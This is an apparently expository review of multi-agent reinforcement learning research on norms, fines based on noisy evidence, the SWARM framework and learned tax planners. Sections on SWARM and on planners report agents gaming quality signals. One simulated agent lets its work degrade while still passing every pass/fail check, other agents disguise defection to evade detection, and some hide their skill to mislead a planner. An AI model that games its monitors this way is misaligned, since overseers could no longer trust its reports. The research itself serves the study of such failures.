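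A signal helps when agents would gain by coordinating but don't know whose turn it is. It can't solve a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma by itself, because defecting earns more whatever the signal shows. If an agent could profit by fishing out of turn, the designer would probably need a sanction too.

### Learning a norm from public sanctions

Agents can't work out which conduct to punish from a signal with no prior meaning, but they can learn this by watching what others punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn this way. The researchers assume that every agent can see every sanction, but not the other agents' rewards or policies. A shared record of when drivers honk at each other would be a real-world equivalent.

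Each agent trains a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent currently sees. Whenever one agent is in range to punish another, the classifier receives a training example, labeled disapproval if the first agent punishes and approval if it doesn't. The agent gets an internal reward for punishing when its classifier predicts disapproval, a penalty twice as large for punishing when it doesn't, and neither if the agent doesn't punish.

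The researchers trained these agents in two games that required both work and agreement about which work to do. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents can replant berries in three colours, and each colour grows faster as it becomes more common. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. Everyone benefits if one colour takes over, but each agent would rather eat than plant. The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where apples grow only if agents clean up one kind more than the other. In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it last did, which makes free riders easy to spot.

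Agents with classifiers earned more as a group than ordinary learners in both games, even after subtracting the losses from being punished. They punished about as often as ordinary learners in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Cleanup, so the improvement must have come from how they used punishment.

The classifier creates a bandwagon effect. If agents happen to punish one kind of behaviour slightly more often early in training, their classifiers learn the pattern and encourage them to punish that behaviour more. This helps the group get past the bottleneck, but it can also lock in a bad norm. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred to red or green.

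In Cleanup, rewards rose early and then fell unless the researchers stopped updating the classifiers partway through training. One possible reason is that once agents abandon a punished behaviour, the classifier gets no new examples of it and stops labelling it as disapproved. When agents could learn only from sanctions they saw directly, they did better than ordinary learners but not as well as with public sanctions.

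The method solves the problem of what to punish but, as with APC, developers could remove the incentive to punish from their own agents.

### Pointless rules that give practice

An agent has no reason to obey a rule until other agents have learned to punish violations, and they get better at punishing only if they encounter violations. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found that adding a pointless rule can help by giving agents more practice at punishing violations.

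In the game, eight agents at a time collected 24 types of berries, each worth 4 points. One type was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate it, other berries were worth only 1 point to that agent. The delay made the cause hard to learn. Any agent could fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the agent that fired it and 35 from its target.

The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, no food was taboo. In the second, an agent that ate the poisonous berry looked a different colour to the others, and whoever punished it received a reward of 35, for a net gain of 15. In the third, this applied to both the poisonous berry and one harmless berry. An agent gains 4 from eating a berry and loses 35 when punished, so avoiding a taboo berry raises its expected reward if the chance of punishment is above 4/35, or about 11%, even if it knows nothing about the poison.

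Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. When that berry was taboo, with or without an extra taboo, agents first learned not to punish the innocent, then became better at punishing violators, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berries. Agents with the extra taboo ate more forbidden berries early in training but fewer later, and they avoided poison better. Some groups with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but groups with both taboos did not.

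The group's total reward was clearly higher with the pointless rule only in the third and fourth of ten stages of training, and each justified punishment still lowered that total by 20. The 2022 journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, likewise concludes that pointless rules can improve welfare indirectly, by helping agents learn to enforce and comply with norms in general.

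However, the game is only a weak social dilemma, because berries grow back quickly and eating poison mainly harms the agent that eats it. The experiment shows that a pointless rule can help agents learn enforcement, but not that it would help them resist a temptation to exploit each other. The taboos are also built into the environment, which rewards agents for punishing violators.

### Stating the rule where agents can see it

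Designers can also give agents a source that they can all read and that declares which actions are punishable. Researchers call this source a classification institution. In *Normative Modules* (2024), such an institution creates a correlated equilibrium in the choice of what to punish, meaning that no agent gains by using a different standard if everyone else punishes according to the institution's declarations.

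Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *Altared Environments*, gave agents such an institution in a version of Allelopathic Harvest. Sixteen agents trained with PPO could visit an "altar" in the middle of the map that displayed the approved berry colour. The colour stayed in an agent's memory after it stepped on the altar. An agent gained a net 10 points for punishing an agent of any other colour and lost 10 for punishing one of the approved colour. The punished agent lost 10 in either case.

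A second condition kept the same rewards but had no altar, so agents had to infer the rule. In a third, agents could punish anyone without gaining or losing anything themselves, and they never agreed on a colour.

Agents filled over 95% of the map with red berries whether the rule was visible on the altar or hidden, but groups that could see the rule earned more and seemed to have fewer free riders. These groups also punished violators increasingly often during training, while groups with the hidden rule largely stopped punishing.

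The altar in these experiments always showed red, so agents could have learned to punish every other colour without reading it. Changing the approved colour between episodes would test whether agents follow the altar. The reward comparison in *Altared Environments* also leaves out what punishers gained or lost. The environment gave a reward of 20 for each correct punishment, and a designer who had to fund these rewards might find the altar less attractive.

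### More recent tests

Since 2025, researchers have closely repeated earlier tests of learning from public sanctions and, in Chiva Gil's work, of reputation norms. The evidence for common signals, pointless rules and altars still seems to come mainly from the original experiments.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) placed a newcomer in a community of scripted agents with one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to use or how to queue. A red cross appeared over any agent that broke the norm. The newcomer had to complete two goals without a violation.

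Some newcomers were deep Q-networks, which use Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. For each norm, the researchers trained a separate network for a million steps. Two versions completed both goals without a violation in only 8% and 13% of test episodes, and in 2% when the layout was new. The weaker version could reach every goal without penalties for violations or collisions, but only 11% of goals with them. It may have learned to avoid acting at all before it learned which actions the community allowed.

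The researchers also tested language models that were only prompted. The best, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55% of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44%, but this rose to 91% when it was told the norm, which suggests that stating the rule clearly can remove much of the difficulty. The models revised their beliefs mostly after their own violations and learned little from watching others comply.

Li and colleagues tested a single newcomer in a community that already had a norm. The newcomer could fail to understand the norm, but it didn't have to coordinate with others to establish it, because the community's sanctions were in place regardless of what it did. When every agent is still learning, the agents have to establish the norm together as well as understand it.

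## Enforcing rules on noisy evidence

In NormGym, a red cross appears over every agent that breaks the norm and no others. Most real enforcers rely on a proxy signal, an observable measure that stands in for the conduct or quality a rule targets. A platform may see only complaints and a competition authority only prices, and either signal can point to the wrong agent. Fines based on accurate detection only have to be large enough to deter defectors, but fines based on a noisy signal also fall on cooperators.

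### The cost of wrongful fines

Suppose an enforcer flags a defector with probability q (the hit rate) and a cooperator with probability e (the false-alarm rate), and fines every flagged agent f. The standard matrix becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 − ef | −ef |
| **Agent defects** | 5 − qf | 1 − qf |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better than defecting if 3 − ef > 5 − qf, or (q − e)f > 2. Against a defector, (q − e)f only has to exceed 1, so a fine larger than 2/(q − e) makes cooperation the best choice in both cases. At that threshold, wrongful fines cost each cooperator an average of 2e/(q − e) per round.

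The table shows the result for a good detector and a poor one. It also shows the result when the enforcer fines an agent only if two independent checks both flag it, which squares both rates.

| Evidence | q | e | Minimum fine | Cost to a cooperator | Payoff for mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good detector** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.86 | 0.29 | 2.71 |
| **Poor detector** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 6.67 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
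| **Good detector, two flags** | 0.64 | 0.01 | 3.17 | 0.03 | 2.97 |
| **Poor detector, two flags** | 0.36 | 0.09 | 7.41 | 0.67 | 2.33 |

With the poor detector, agents that all cooperate earn 1 each, the same as if they all defected with no rule. If the fines are lost, governance leaves agents better off only when 2e/(q − e) is below 2, which means the hit rate q must be more than twice the false-alarm rate e.

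Requiring two flags lets more defectors escape, so the fine must rise to compensate. Cooperators are still much better off, because the false-alarm rate falls faster than the hit rate. This works only if the two checks' errors are independent. Two classifiers trained on the same data may well flag the same innocent agents.

As a rule persuades more agents to cooperate, a larger share of its fines falls on cooperators. If 95% of agents cooperate, a detector that flags 80% of defectors and 10% of cooperators will wrongly flag 9.5% of the population and correctly flag 4%, so about 70% of the fines fall on cooperators. A designer therefore can't judge how well the rule deters defection by the share of fines that fall on defectors, because that share is zero when everyone cooperates.

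### Returning the fines

An enforcer can give each agent's fine to its partner instead of destroying the money. An agent's own choice affects only the fine it pays, so its incentives stay the same. Two cooperators pay each other equal amounts on average, so each earns an average of 3, even with the poor detector. Governance is then worthwhile whenever q is greater than e, provided that agents can afford the fines and the system costs little to run.

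Sharing the fines equally is less effective in small groups because each agent gets part of its own fine back. In a pair, it gets back half, so the minimum fine doubles. With 100 agents, it gets back 1%, so the minimum fine barely changes.

If the penalty goes to the partner and the partner also supplies the evidence, the partner profits from a false accusation. Paying the penalty into a central fund avoids this, and some mechanisms also estimate how reliable each agent's reports are.

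Paying the fine to the partner doesn't remove the noise from each agent's reward. With the poor detector and a fine of 6.67, a cooperator facing a cooperator receives 3 in 58% of rounds, −3.67 in 21% and 9.67 in the other 21%. The average is still 3, but a learner has to estimate it from these varying rewards.

### Learning from noisy rewards

Suppose a designer wants cooperation to be better than defection by 0.45 against a cooperator. The fine must be 3.5 with the good detector and about 8.2 with the poor one. The larger fine makes rewards vary much more, so an agent needs about ten times as many rounds to tell the two actions apart with the same confidence.

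A single mistake can also reverse what an agent has learned. Consider a well-trained agent with a learning rate of 0.1 that places no weight on future rewards. Under the poor detector, one wrongful fine lowers its estimated value of cooperation by about 0.57. This exceeds the 0.45 gap between its estimates for cooperation and defection, so the agent may switch to defection. Under the good detector, the estimate drops by 0.32, and cooperation still has the higher estimate.

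Cooperation also depends on whether chance failures affect both agents at once. In one game, a joint project pays each agent either 5 or nothing. The chance of success is 20% if neither agent cooperates, 50% if one does and 90% if both do. Cooperating costs 2.5, so the average payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. In simulations, two Q-learners observed only their own payoffs and explored 5% of the time. Both cooperated in 48% of rounds when they succeeded or failed together, but in only 5% when each agent's success was drawn separately.

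The cooperative phases lasted about equally long in both versions, but the agents took much longer to escape from mutual defection when their luck was independent. A run of shared failures lowers both agents' estimates of what defection earns, so they may try cooperation at the same time and find that it works. With independent luck, one agent usually tries cooperation alone, earns little, and makes defection more rewarding for the other. An enforcer's mistakes might have a similar effect. If so, errors that hit a whole group would do less lasting damage than errors that hit one agent at a time. This would need a separate test, because these agents faced noisy payoffs but no fines.

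The hit rate and the false-alarm rate can change during training if the agents do the judging. Ren and colleagues found that LR2 agents initially earned less by cooperating than by defecting, but came to earn more by cooperating as they learned to score each other. When the temptation to defect was greater, the agents had more trouble identifying cooperators, so the rewards for cooperating fell quickly and cooperation died out. A detector that performs well in a mild dilemma may therefore be much less accurate in a harder one.

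### Punishments that end

Agents that punish by withdrawing cooperation face the same problem. If two cooperators follow grim trigger and rely on the good detector, a false alarm permanently ends their cooperation after only about five rounds on average.

The agents could instead punish by defecting for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperating again. With a discount factor of 0.95, three rounds is the shortest punishment that makes defecting unprofitable. Wrongful punishments still take up more than a third of the time, but the agents earn about 2.27 a round. This is less than the 2.71 they would earn under the smallest adequate fine, but nobody has to collect money.

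Q-learners can discover temporary punishments on their own. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) adapted a classic economic model in which firms see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that a rival has produced too much or that demand was weak. The algorithms learned to collude without communicating or being told to. They responded to low prices with price wars that began harshly and then faded, whether the cause was a real deviation or weak demand.

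Collusion is cooperation between sellers at their customers' expense, so a regulator would want to prevent it. But the result is encouraging for the designer of a cooperative system, because it shows that learners can sustain an arrangement even though they sometimes punish innocent participants.

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) is a theoretical study of firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. If the firms remember enough past rounds, are patient enough and face little monitoring noise, there are learning parameters for which every stochastically stable state is collusive. Stochastically stable states are those in which the learning process spends almost all its time when random disturbances are very rare. If the firms are identical, their joint profit can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. The theorem shows only that such parameters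 exist, so a designer can't assume that an ordinary learner has them, and it covers only small amounts of noise.

### Agents that don't know which game they are playing

Noise can also affect the information agents have about their own incentives. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, trained agents under uncertainty about whether their interests conflicted. Ten deep Q-networks met in pairs to play a public goods game with four coins each. The multiplier on contributions varied from 0.5 to 3.5 between meetings. Each contributed coin returns half the multiplier to its owner, so contributing raises an agent's own payoff when the multiplier is above 2. Between 1 and 2 the game is a social dilemma, and below 1 contributing lowers the pair's total payoff.

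In the noisy version, each agent saw the multiplier with a random error whose standard deviation was 2. This error is large enough that, when the true multiplier is 3.5, an agent sees a figure below 2 about 23% of the time and may conclude that it should keep its coins.

The researchers separately tested stern judging, a reputation norm, and the introspective reward that Anastassacos and colleagues had used. The table shows how often agents contributed.

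| True multiplier | Accurate information | Noisy information | Noisy, with reputation | Noisy, with introspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5 (contributing is wasteful)** | 0% | 9% | 22% | 31% |
| **1.5 (social dilemma)** | 78% | 16% | 33% | 45% |
| **3.5 (interests agree)** | 98% | 40% | 65% | 78% |

The most worrying result is in the last row, where the learners had no conflict of interest but contributed only 40% of the time. A selfish agent making the best use of a single noisy reading would contribute whenever the reading was above 2, which would happen 77% of the time. The noise must therefore have disrupted their learning as well as removing information.

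The fall in cooperation from 78% to 16% in the social dilemma is harder to interpret, because the agents cooperated often when they had accurate information, even though defecting was the better choice for each of them. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the networks may have carried over behavior from games with higher multipliers, which made up half the training range. Some of the cooperation that noise removed may therefore have been a learning error.

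Reputation helped when agents were uncertain about the game, but the judge used the true multiplier and left reputations unchanged when contributing would have been wasteful. Reputation might have helped much less if the judge had also used uncertain information.

Adding seed agents increased cooperation in the dilemma, but also where cooperation was harmful. When seed agents made up 90% of the population, cooperation at a multiplier of 0.5 reached 45%. Combining seed agents with introspective rewards reduced that rate to 13%.

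Orzan and colleagues also trained Q-learners that used tables instead of networks and received accurate information. Unlike the agents of Anastassacos and colleagues, these agents needed only reputation, without seeds, to cooperate in the social dilemma, even though cooperating produced only three times what the cooperator gave up. Orzan's agents explored 1% of the time instead of 10%, which may have made it easier to learn what reputations meant.

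*Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024) studies public goods games in which agents value more than one objective. With non-linear utilities, two agents can respond differently to the same average reward because one dislikes risk more, so fines based on noisy evidence may not deter them equally.

### Turning evidence into a probability

An enforcer that only flags or clears an agent discards information about how sure it was. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) presents SWARM, a simulation framework that keeps this information. Each interaction between two agents is either beneficial or harmful, but nobody can observe which. SWARM estimates the probability that it was beneficial and bases payoffs and penalties on that estimate.

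The proxy score combines four signals, each between −1 and 1. Task progress has a weight of 0.4. The other three, weighted 0.2 each, are how much work had to be redone, how often a verifier rejected the output or found misuse of tools, and how engaged the other agent was.

For example, an interaction might show a little progress (0.2), one round of rework (which scores −0.4), no rejections or misuse (1) and no change in engagement (0). In the baseline settings, a beneficial interaction produces 2 units of surplus for the two agents, while a harmful one loses them 1 unit and does 2 units of harm to others.

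1. The proxy score is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.2.
2. The probability that the interaction was beneficial is p = 1/(1 + e^(−2 × 0.2)), or about 0.60. (Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.)
3. The expected surplus is 0.60 × 2 − 0.40 × 1 = 0.80, which the agents split equally.
4. The expected harm to others is 0.40 × 2 = 0.80.

A setting called ρ determines how much of the expected harm each agent pays for. Leaving out taxes, reputation and other transfers, each agent receives:

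payoff = half the surplus − ρ × expected harm

At ρ = 0, each agent earns 0.40 and ignores the harm. At ρ = 1, each loses the full 0.80 and ends up with −0.40, so the interaction is no longer worthwhile for either.

But full charging counts the harm twice, because each of the two agents is charged for all of it. The total charge is 1.60 for 0.80 of harm. Setting ρ to 0.5 charges the harm once and leaves both agents at zero, which is correct here because the surplus only just covers the harm. With double charging, an interaction is profitable only if its probability of being beneficial is above 0.71, even though interactions with a probability between 0.60 and 0.71 would also do more good than harm.

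### What SWARM's results measure

Aiersilan and Savitt ran each setting with five random seeds. They measured toxicity (the average probability that an accepted interaction was harmful) and welfare (the agents' total payoff). When they raised ρ from 0 to 1, welfare fell steadily from 262 to −67, while toxicity stayed at 0.315.

The agents in the main experiments followed scripts, so the charge changed their earnings but couldn't affect toxicity. Honest agents did good work and deceptive ones kept deceiving, whatever the charge.

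The apparent collapse in welfare therefore comes largely from how harm to others is counted. The welfare figure omits this harm at ρ = 0, subtracts it once at ρ = 0.5, and subtracts it twice at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.5, welfare is +97. Since the interactions were equally harmful at every setting, their value to everyone involved was presumably close to 97 throughout, if the charges count as transfers.

Leaving harm out of the welfare measure can make less honest populations look better off. *System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems*, a summary of the SWARM project, reports that populations with 20% honest agents had 55% higher welfare than fully honest ones. It describes this as a measurement artifact that disappears once ρ is at least 0.5.

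SWARM also includes more familiar forms of governance. A transaction tax takes a share of what agents transfer to each other. Random audits penalise the violations they find. A circuit breaker temporarily freezes an agent if its recent toxicity passes a threshold or it accumulates too many violations. Reputation decay reduces every agent's reputation at regular intervals, so that they can't rely indefinitely on past good conduct. If agents keep 85% of their reputation each time, less than half remains after five intervals.

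A strict combination of these measures produced 40% less welfare than the ungoverned baseline (108.5 compared with 181.4), and toxicity was 0.300 in both. But the strict scenario had seven agents, including an adversarial one, while the baseline had five. The payoffs also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the welfare loss governance caused.

Changing one measure at a time within the strict scenario gives better evidence.

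| Change | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| **Tax: 0% to 30%** | 0.294 to 0.313 | 136 to 72 |
| **Audits: none to half of interactions** | 0.299 to 0.300 | 112 to 107 |
| **Reputation kept: 100% to 70%** | 0.292 to 0.303 | 118 to 108 |
| **Freeze threshold: 0.80 to 0.35** | 0.327 to 0.300 | 147 to 109 |
| **Freeze threshold: 0.35 to 0.20** | 0.300 to 0.335 | 109 to 38 |

Only the circuit breaker reduced toxicity appreciably, and only at a threshold of 0.35. The lowest threshold, 0.20, backfired, and an estimate for honest agents helps explain why. Their interactions had an average probability of 0.74 of being beneficial, which means a toxicity of 0.26, so the lowest threshold would wrongly freeze typical honest agents.

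Even flawless work has a measured toxicity of 0.12, because the formula turns a perfect proxy score of 1 into a probability of only 0.88. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that the formula needs calibration against human judgements. If it were calibrated, about 60% of the interactions given a probability of 0.60 would turn out to be beneficial. Until someone checks this, the probabilities are scores on an arbitrary scale.

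Audits and taxes failed to improve conduct, but this is weak evidence against either because scripted agents can't be deterred. In companion simulations, Aiersilan and Savitt combined the harm charge with an adaptive threshold for accepting interactions. At full charging, the adaptive threshold cut toxicity by 34% and raised welfare by 137% compared with a fixed one. They also report that welfare recovered substantially when agents could improve their work after a rejection. These results suggest that the charge is more useful when behaviour can change, but they don't show how agents trained by reinforcement learning in a social dilemma would respond.

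### When agents optimise the signal

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. Synthesis AI's *AI Safety II*, a company blog post, lists four versions: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect a quality signal. In the regressional version, an enforcer that rewards the highest scores partly rewards errors that happened to raise the score. In the extremal version, a score that tracks quality in the ordinary range stops doing so at the extremes. In the causal version, engagement might accompany good work without causing it, so raising engagement does not improve the work. In the adversarial version, agents deliberately exploit the gap between the signal and actual quality.

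SWARM's proxy score is open to this. An agent that makes no progress on the task but keeps its partner fully engaged, causes no rework and avoids rejections scores 0.6. The formula turns this into a probability of 0.77, slightly above the 0.74 average for honest agents. Using a probability instead of a yes-or-no label doesn't help, because the inputs are misleading.

Keeping the probability does help when gaming leaves traces in those inputs. Aiersilan and Savitt describe a companion study of one simulated agent that optimised itself to cut costs. Over 579 interactions, it first built up a good record, then let quality drift, and finally produced openly degraded work, cutting the cost per interaction by 98%. It kept passing every yes-or-no test, including acceptance rates and benchmarks, but every continuous measure detected the decline, including the trend in toxicity and the variation in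 quality.

The study shows that a pass mark can hide a steady decline, because an agent just above the mark looks the same as one far above it. It doesn't establish that continuous measures are safe once agents' rewards depend on them, because its agent was trying to cut costs while still passing yes-or-no tests. An agent rewarded for keeping its estimated toxicity low would have had a reason to manipulate that estimate too.

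Signals can also penalise good conduct. In another companion experiment, language models prompted to behave safely received slightly worse toxicity scores because the scoring program rated their cautious language as less cooperative. The experiment did not train the models on this score, but a learner trained on it might gradually stop being cautious.

Learners could respond to a fine by gaming the signal that triggers it. With the good detector and a fine of 3.5, an agent facing a cooperator earns 2.65 by cooperating and 2.2 by defecting. Suppose disguising a defection lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5 and its chance of being flagged from 0.8 to 0.3. Disguised defection then earns 5 − 0.5 − 0.3 × 3.5 = 3.45, so a learner that discovers the disguise will prefer it to cooperating.

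Raising the fine above 7.5 would deter disguised defection, but it would also increase the cost of wrongful fines from 0.35 to more than 0.75 a round and make disguise even more attractive compared with open defection. If disguise lowered the hit rate to the false-alarm rate of 0.1, no fine based on this signal would deter disguised defection.

Auditing conduct directly can close the gap if the audits detect disguised defection. Suppose an enforcer accurately audits one round in ten and fines an agent only for defection found in the audit. A fine above 20 would deter both open and disguised defection, and cooperators would never be fined. However, an agent that defects in only 5% of rounds, while exploring, would be fined about once every 200 rounds. Until its first fine, each defection would look profitable.

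## Training a rule-maker alongside the agents

For most of the rules described so far, a designer chose the settings in advance. That is difficult when the designer doesn't know the agents' payoffs, or when a change aimed at one agent alters everyone else's incentives. The designer can instead train a planner, another learning system that adjusts the rule and receives a reward based on how well the agents do under it. The payer that Ivanov and colleagues trained to set payments in the Coin Game was such a planner.

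### The two-level problem

A planner should judge a rule by the welfare it produces after the agents have adapted. Suppose two agents in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma always defect, and the planner introduces a fine of 2.5 with perfect detection. Their total reward immediately falls from 2 to −3, and a planner that judged the fine at that point would abandon it. Once the agents learn to cooperate, their total reward rises to 6.

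It could also abolish a good rule by mistake. With the good detector from the previous section and the smallest adequate fine, two cooperators earn a total of about 5.4, because they are sometimes fined wrongly. Abolishing the fine immediately raises their total to 6, but the total falls to 2 once the agents learn to defect.

The planner's problem is therefore to choose the rule that maximises

welfare (rule, policies that the agents learn under that rule)

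Training a rule-maker alongside the agents is called bilevel optimisation, because solving the rule-maker's outer problem requires the solution to the agents' inner problem. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds the cost of incentives to the outer problem, so the rule-maker weighs the benefit of influencing the agents against what it pays them.

Training the planner and the agents together makes the learning problem less stable, because the agents' rewards shift whenever the planner changes the rule, and the planner's rewards shift as the agents learn. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* splits the planner's work into two phases for a single agent. The planner first estimates which payments would change the agent's behaviour, then uses them. If the agent learns well enough and both phases include enough exploration, the average welfare lost per round shrinks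 towards zero.

### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to set income taxes in a simulated economy called Gather-Trade-Build. Four or ten agents collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. Each house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. An agent's utility increases with coins, but by less for each extra coin as the agent gets richer, and decreases with labour.

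| | Agents | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| **What they see** | Nearby map, own goods and skill, market prices, tax rates | All agents' goods and past incomes, market prices, tax rates, but not skills |
| **What they choose** | Where to move, what to trade, when to build | A tax rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of 5 percentage points |
| **How often** | Every step | Every 100 steps, which make up a tax year |
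| **Reward** | Change in own utility | Change in social welfare |

With 21 possible rates for each bracket, there are about 1.8 billion tax schedules, far too many to test one by one. Training repeats the following steps:

1. At the start of a tax year, the planner observes the economy and sets the seven rates.
2. The agents see the rates and act for 100 steps.
3. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the taxes and divides the revenue equally among the agents.
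4. After ten tax years, the economy resets.
5. The agents' network learns from their after-tax utility, and the planner's network learns from social welfare. Both use PPO.

Early in training, an agent that works badly may lose more from labour and taxes than it earns, and so learn to do nothing. To prevent this, the researchers introduced labour costs gradually, and then taxes. They also made the planner set highly random tax rates at first, so that agents practised under many schedules before the planner began to optimise. When the planner started optimising too soon, it failed to improve welfare, partly because the agents were still behaving badly, which made its rewards misleading.

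This practice also helps the planner avoid judging rules too early. Agents that can see the rates, and have worked under many others, can respond to a new schedule within the year, so the planner doesn't have to wait for them to learn its effects from scratch.

Two features limit what the experiment shows about cooperation. Gather-Trade-Build wasn't designed as a social dilemma, so higher welfare there doesn't mean that agents stopped exploiting each other. Also, each agent acts on its own observations, but they all share one network, so they are not independent learners.

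### What the planner learned

The researchers first tested the planner in a simpler economy, where 100 agents each decide once how much to work. Tax theory has a solution for this case, the Saez formula, and the planner learned nearly the same tax schedule and produced nearly the same welfare.

In Gather-Trade-Build, the planner outperformed the same formula, tuned to work as well as possible, on two measures of welfare. The first averages the agents' utilities with more weight on poorer agents, and the second multiplies equality by total income. With four agents, the planner did 8% better on the first and 12% better on the second. With ten agents on a similar map, it did 2% and 8.6% better.

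The planner did better partly because the Saez formula assumes that one agent's response to taxes doesn't affect the others. In the four-agent economy, only the most skilled builder earned enough to reach the second-highest bracket. When the rate for that bracket rose, the builder bought less wood and stone, and the poorest agents earned less from selling them.

The agents also learned to reduce their taxes by moving income between years. Under a schedule that taxes the first 100 coins earned in a year at 50% and the rest at 10%, an agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, but one that earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays only 60. This works only if rates fall somewhere as income rises, and Zheng and colleagues didn't observe it under a schedule modelled on US federal taxes, whose rates only rise. The planner's rates did fall in places. Its schedule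 lost revenue as agents shifted more income, but still collected more than any alternative.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes a larger simulation called TaxAI, in which up to 10,000 households decide how much to work, spend and save. Households trained by MARL also learned to avoid taxes there. The four agents in the smaller economy were already shifting income, though Rawat suggests that the smaller economy couldn't have shown tax avoidance.

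A later method for the same simulation handles 1,000 households by having each respond to the population's overall distribution instead of to every other household. Training alternates between the households learning under a fixed tax policy and the planner learning while the households' behavior stays fixed. Rawat reports that the resulting policy produced four times as much output per person as the Saez formula and 19 times as much as the 2022 US tax schedule. Gains this large probably reflect how badly those schedules suited the simulated economy, and they are a poor guide to what better taxes could achieve elsewhere.

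### Planners that model the agents

Trying out rules on real agents can be slow and costly. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, let a planner practise on a learned model of the agents. Their method, SWM-AP, works as follows:

1. The planner tries rules on the actual agents and records what happens.
2. One network reads each complete record and infers a hidden trait for every agent, such as its skill. Another uses these traits, the current state and the rule to predict what will happen next.
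3. A further network learns to infer the same traits from an unfinished record, since the planner has to act before it has seen everything.
4. The planner trains on both the recorded episodes and predicted ones.

In one task, the planner chose where to place five facilities for 32 scripted agents with different hidden preferences. SWM-AP needed about 275,000 training steps to reach a reward of 6.43, 22% fewer than a PPO planner without a model. But its final reward, averaged over three runs, was only 1% higher (6.62 compared with 6.55). MBPO, another planner with a model, took longer than PPO to reach the same reward, so having a model doesn't by itself make training faster.

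The researchers also tested SWM-AP in the four-agent Gather-Trade-Build economy, where the agents were learning. It kept total income close to the PPO planner's and made incomes more equal. This test is more relevant to MARL because the theory behind the method assumes that an agent with a given trait always responds to a rule in the same way. Learning agents change how they respond, so a model trained on their past behaviour can become outdated.

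### Agents that anticipate the model

An agent may also change its behaviour to mislead the planner. Suppose a planner taxes everyone at 20% in the first year, then raises the rate to 60% for any agent that appears highly skilled. A skilled agent that earns 100 coins in both years keeps 80 + 40 = 120. If it earns only 60 in the first year, it passes as unskilled and still pays 20% when it earns 100 in the second, so it keeps 48 + 80 = 128. The agent does less work and keeps more, but it produces 160 coins instead of 200.

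A planner that has to set the same rates for everyone can also face this problem. In the four-agent economy, the rate for the second-highest bracket in effect applied to only one agent, and that agent could have gained by hiding its skill. Rawat cites a related warning from a 2025 review by Tacchetti and colleagues that models trained to imitate people's responses are unreliable when people know they are being modelled and act strategically.

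*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution for planners that rely on agents' reports. Its planner starts without knowing the agents' beliefs, so it initially pays enough to make honesty worthwhile under a wide range of possibilities, then narrows the range and reduces the payments as it learns more. The agents report truthfully with high probability throughout, and the total overpayment grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. After 100 times as many rounds, the average overpayment per round is about a tenth as large. No adaptive planner can do better in the long run. However, the guarantee applies to rational agents that submit reports, and a learner that is still exploring may misreport even when honesty pays more.

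### Turning a trained planner into a readable rule

In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) trained a planner to divide shared resources and then worked out the rule it followed. In their simulation, 50 individuals form a network, and each is at the centre of a local pool shared with its neighbours. Cooperators contribute to every pool they belong to, the pools grow, and the planner decides how to split each one. An individual whose resources fall too low can no longer cooperate.

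Splitting every pool equally gave individuals no reason to contribute, and cooperation collapsed. Splitting in proportion to contributions kept cooperation at about 50%, but left many defectors too poor to cooperate again. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, the trained planner raised cooperation to nearly 100%. It also cut the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, to about 0.3, compared with 0.65 under proportional splitting.

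The planner needed a lot of help to learn this. Hand-written rules ran some of the early training episodes as examples for the planner to learn from. In some versions, the researchers also gave the planner an extra incentive to imitate these rules and phased this incentive out during the first half of training. The rules were equal splitting, proportional splitting and a rule from earlier work with people that shifts between the two depending on the state of the pool. A run counted as successful if cooperation exceeded 90%.

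| Teachers | Imitation | Successful runs | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | No | 0 of 8 | 5% |
| **All three** | No | 0 of 8 | 24% |
| **Equal and proportional** | Yes | 0 of 8 | 61% |
| **All three** | Yes | 7 of 8 | 94% |

Without good teachers, the planner's early mistakes pushed the population into defection, which left the planner little chance to discover what would have worked. So a designer may still need a reasonable hand-written rule to train a better one.

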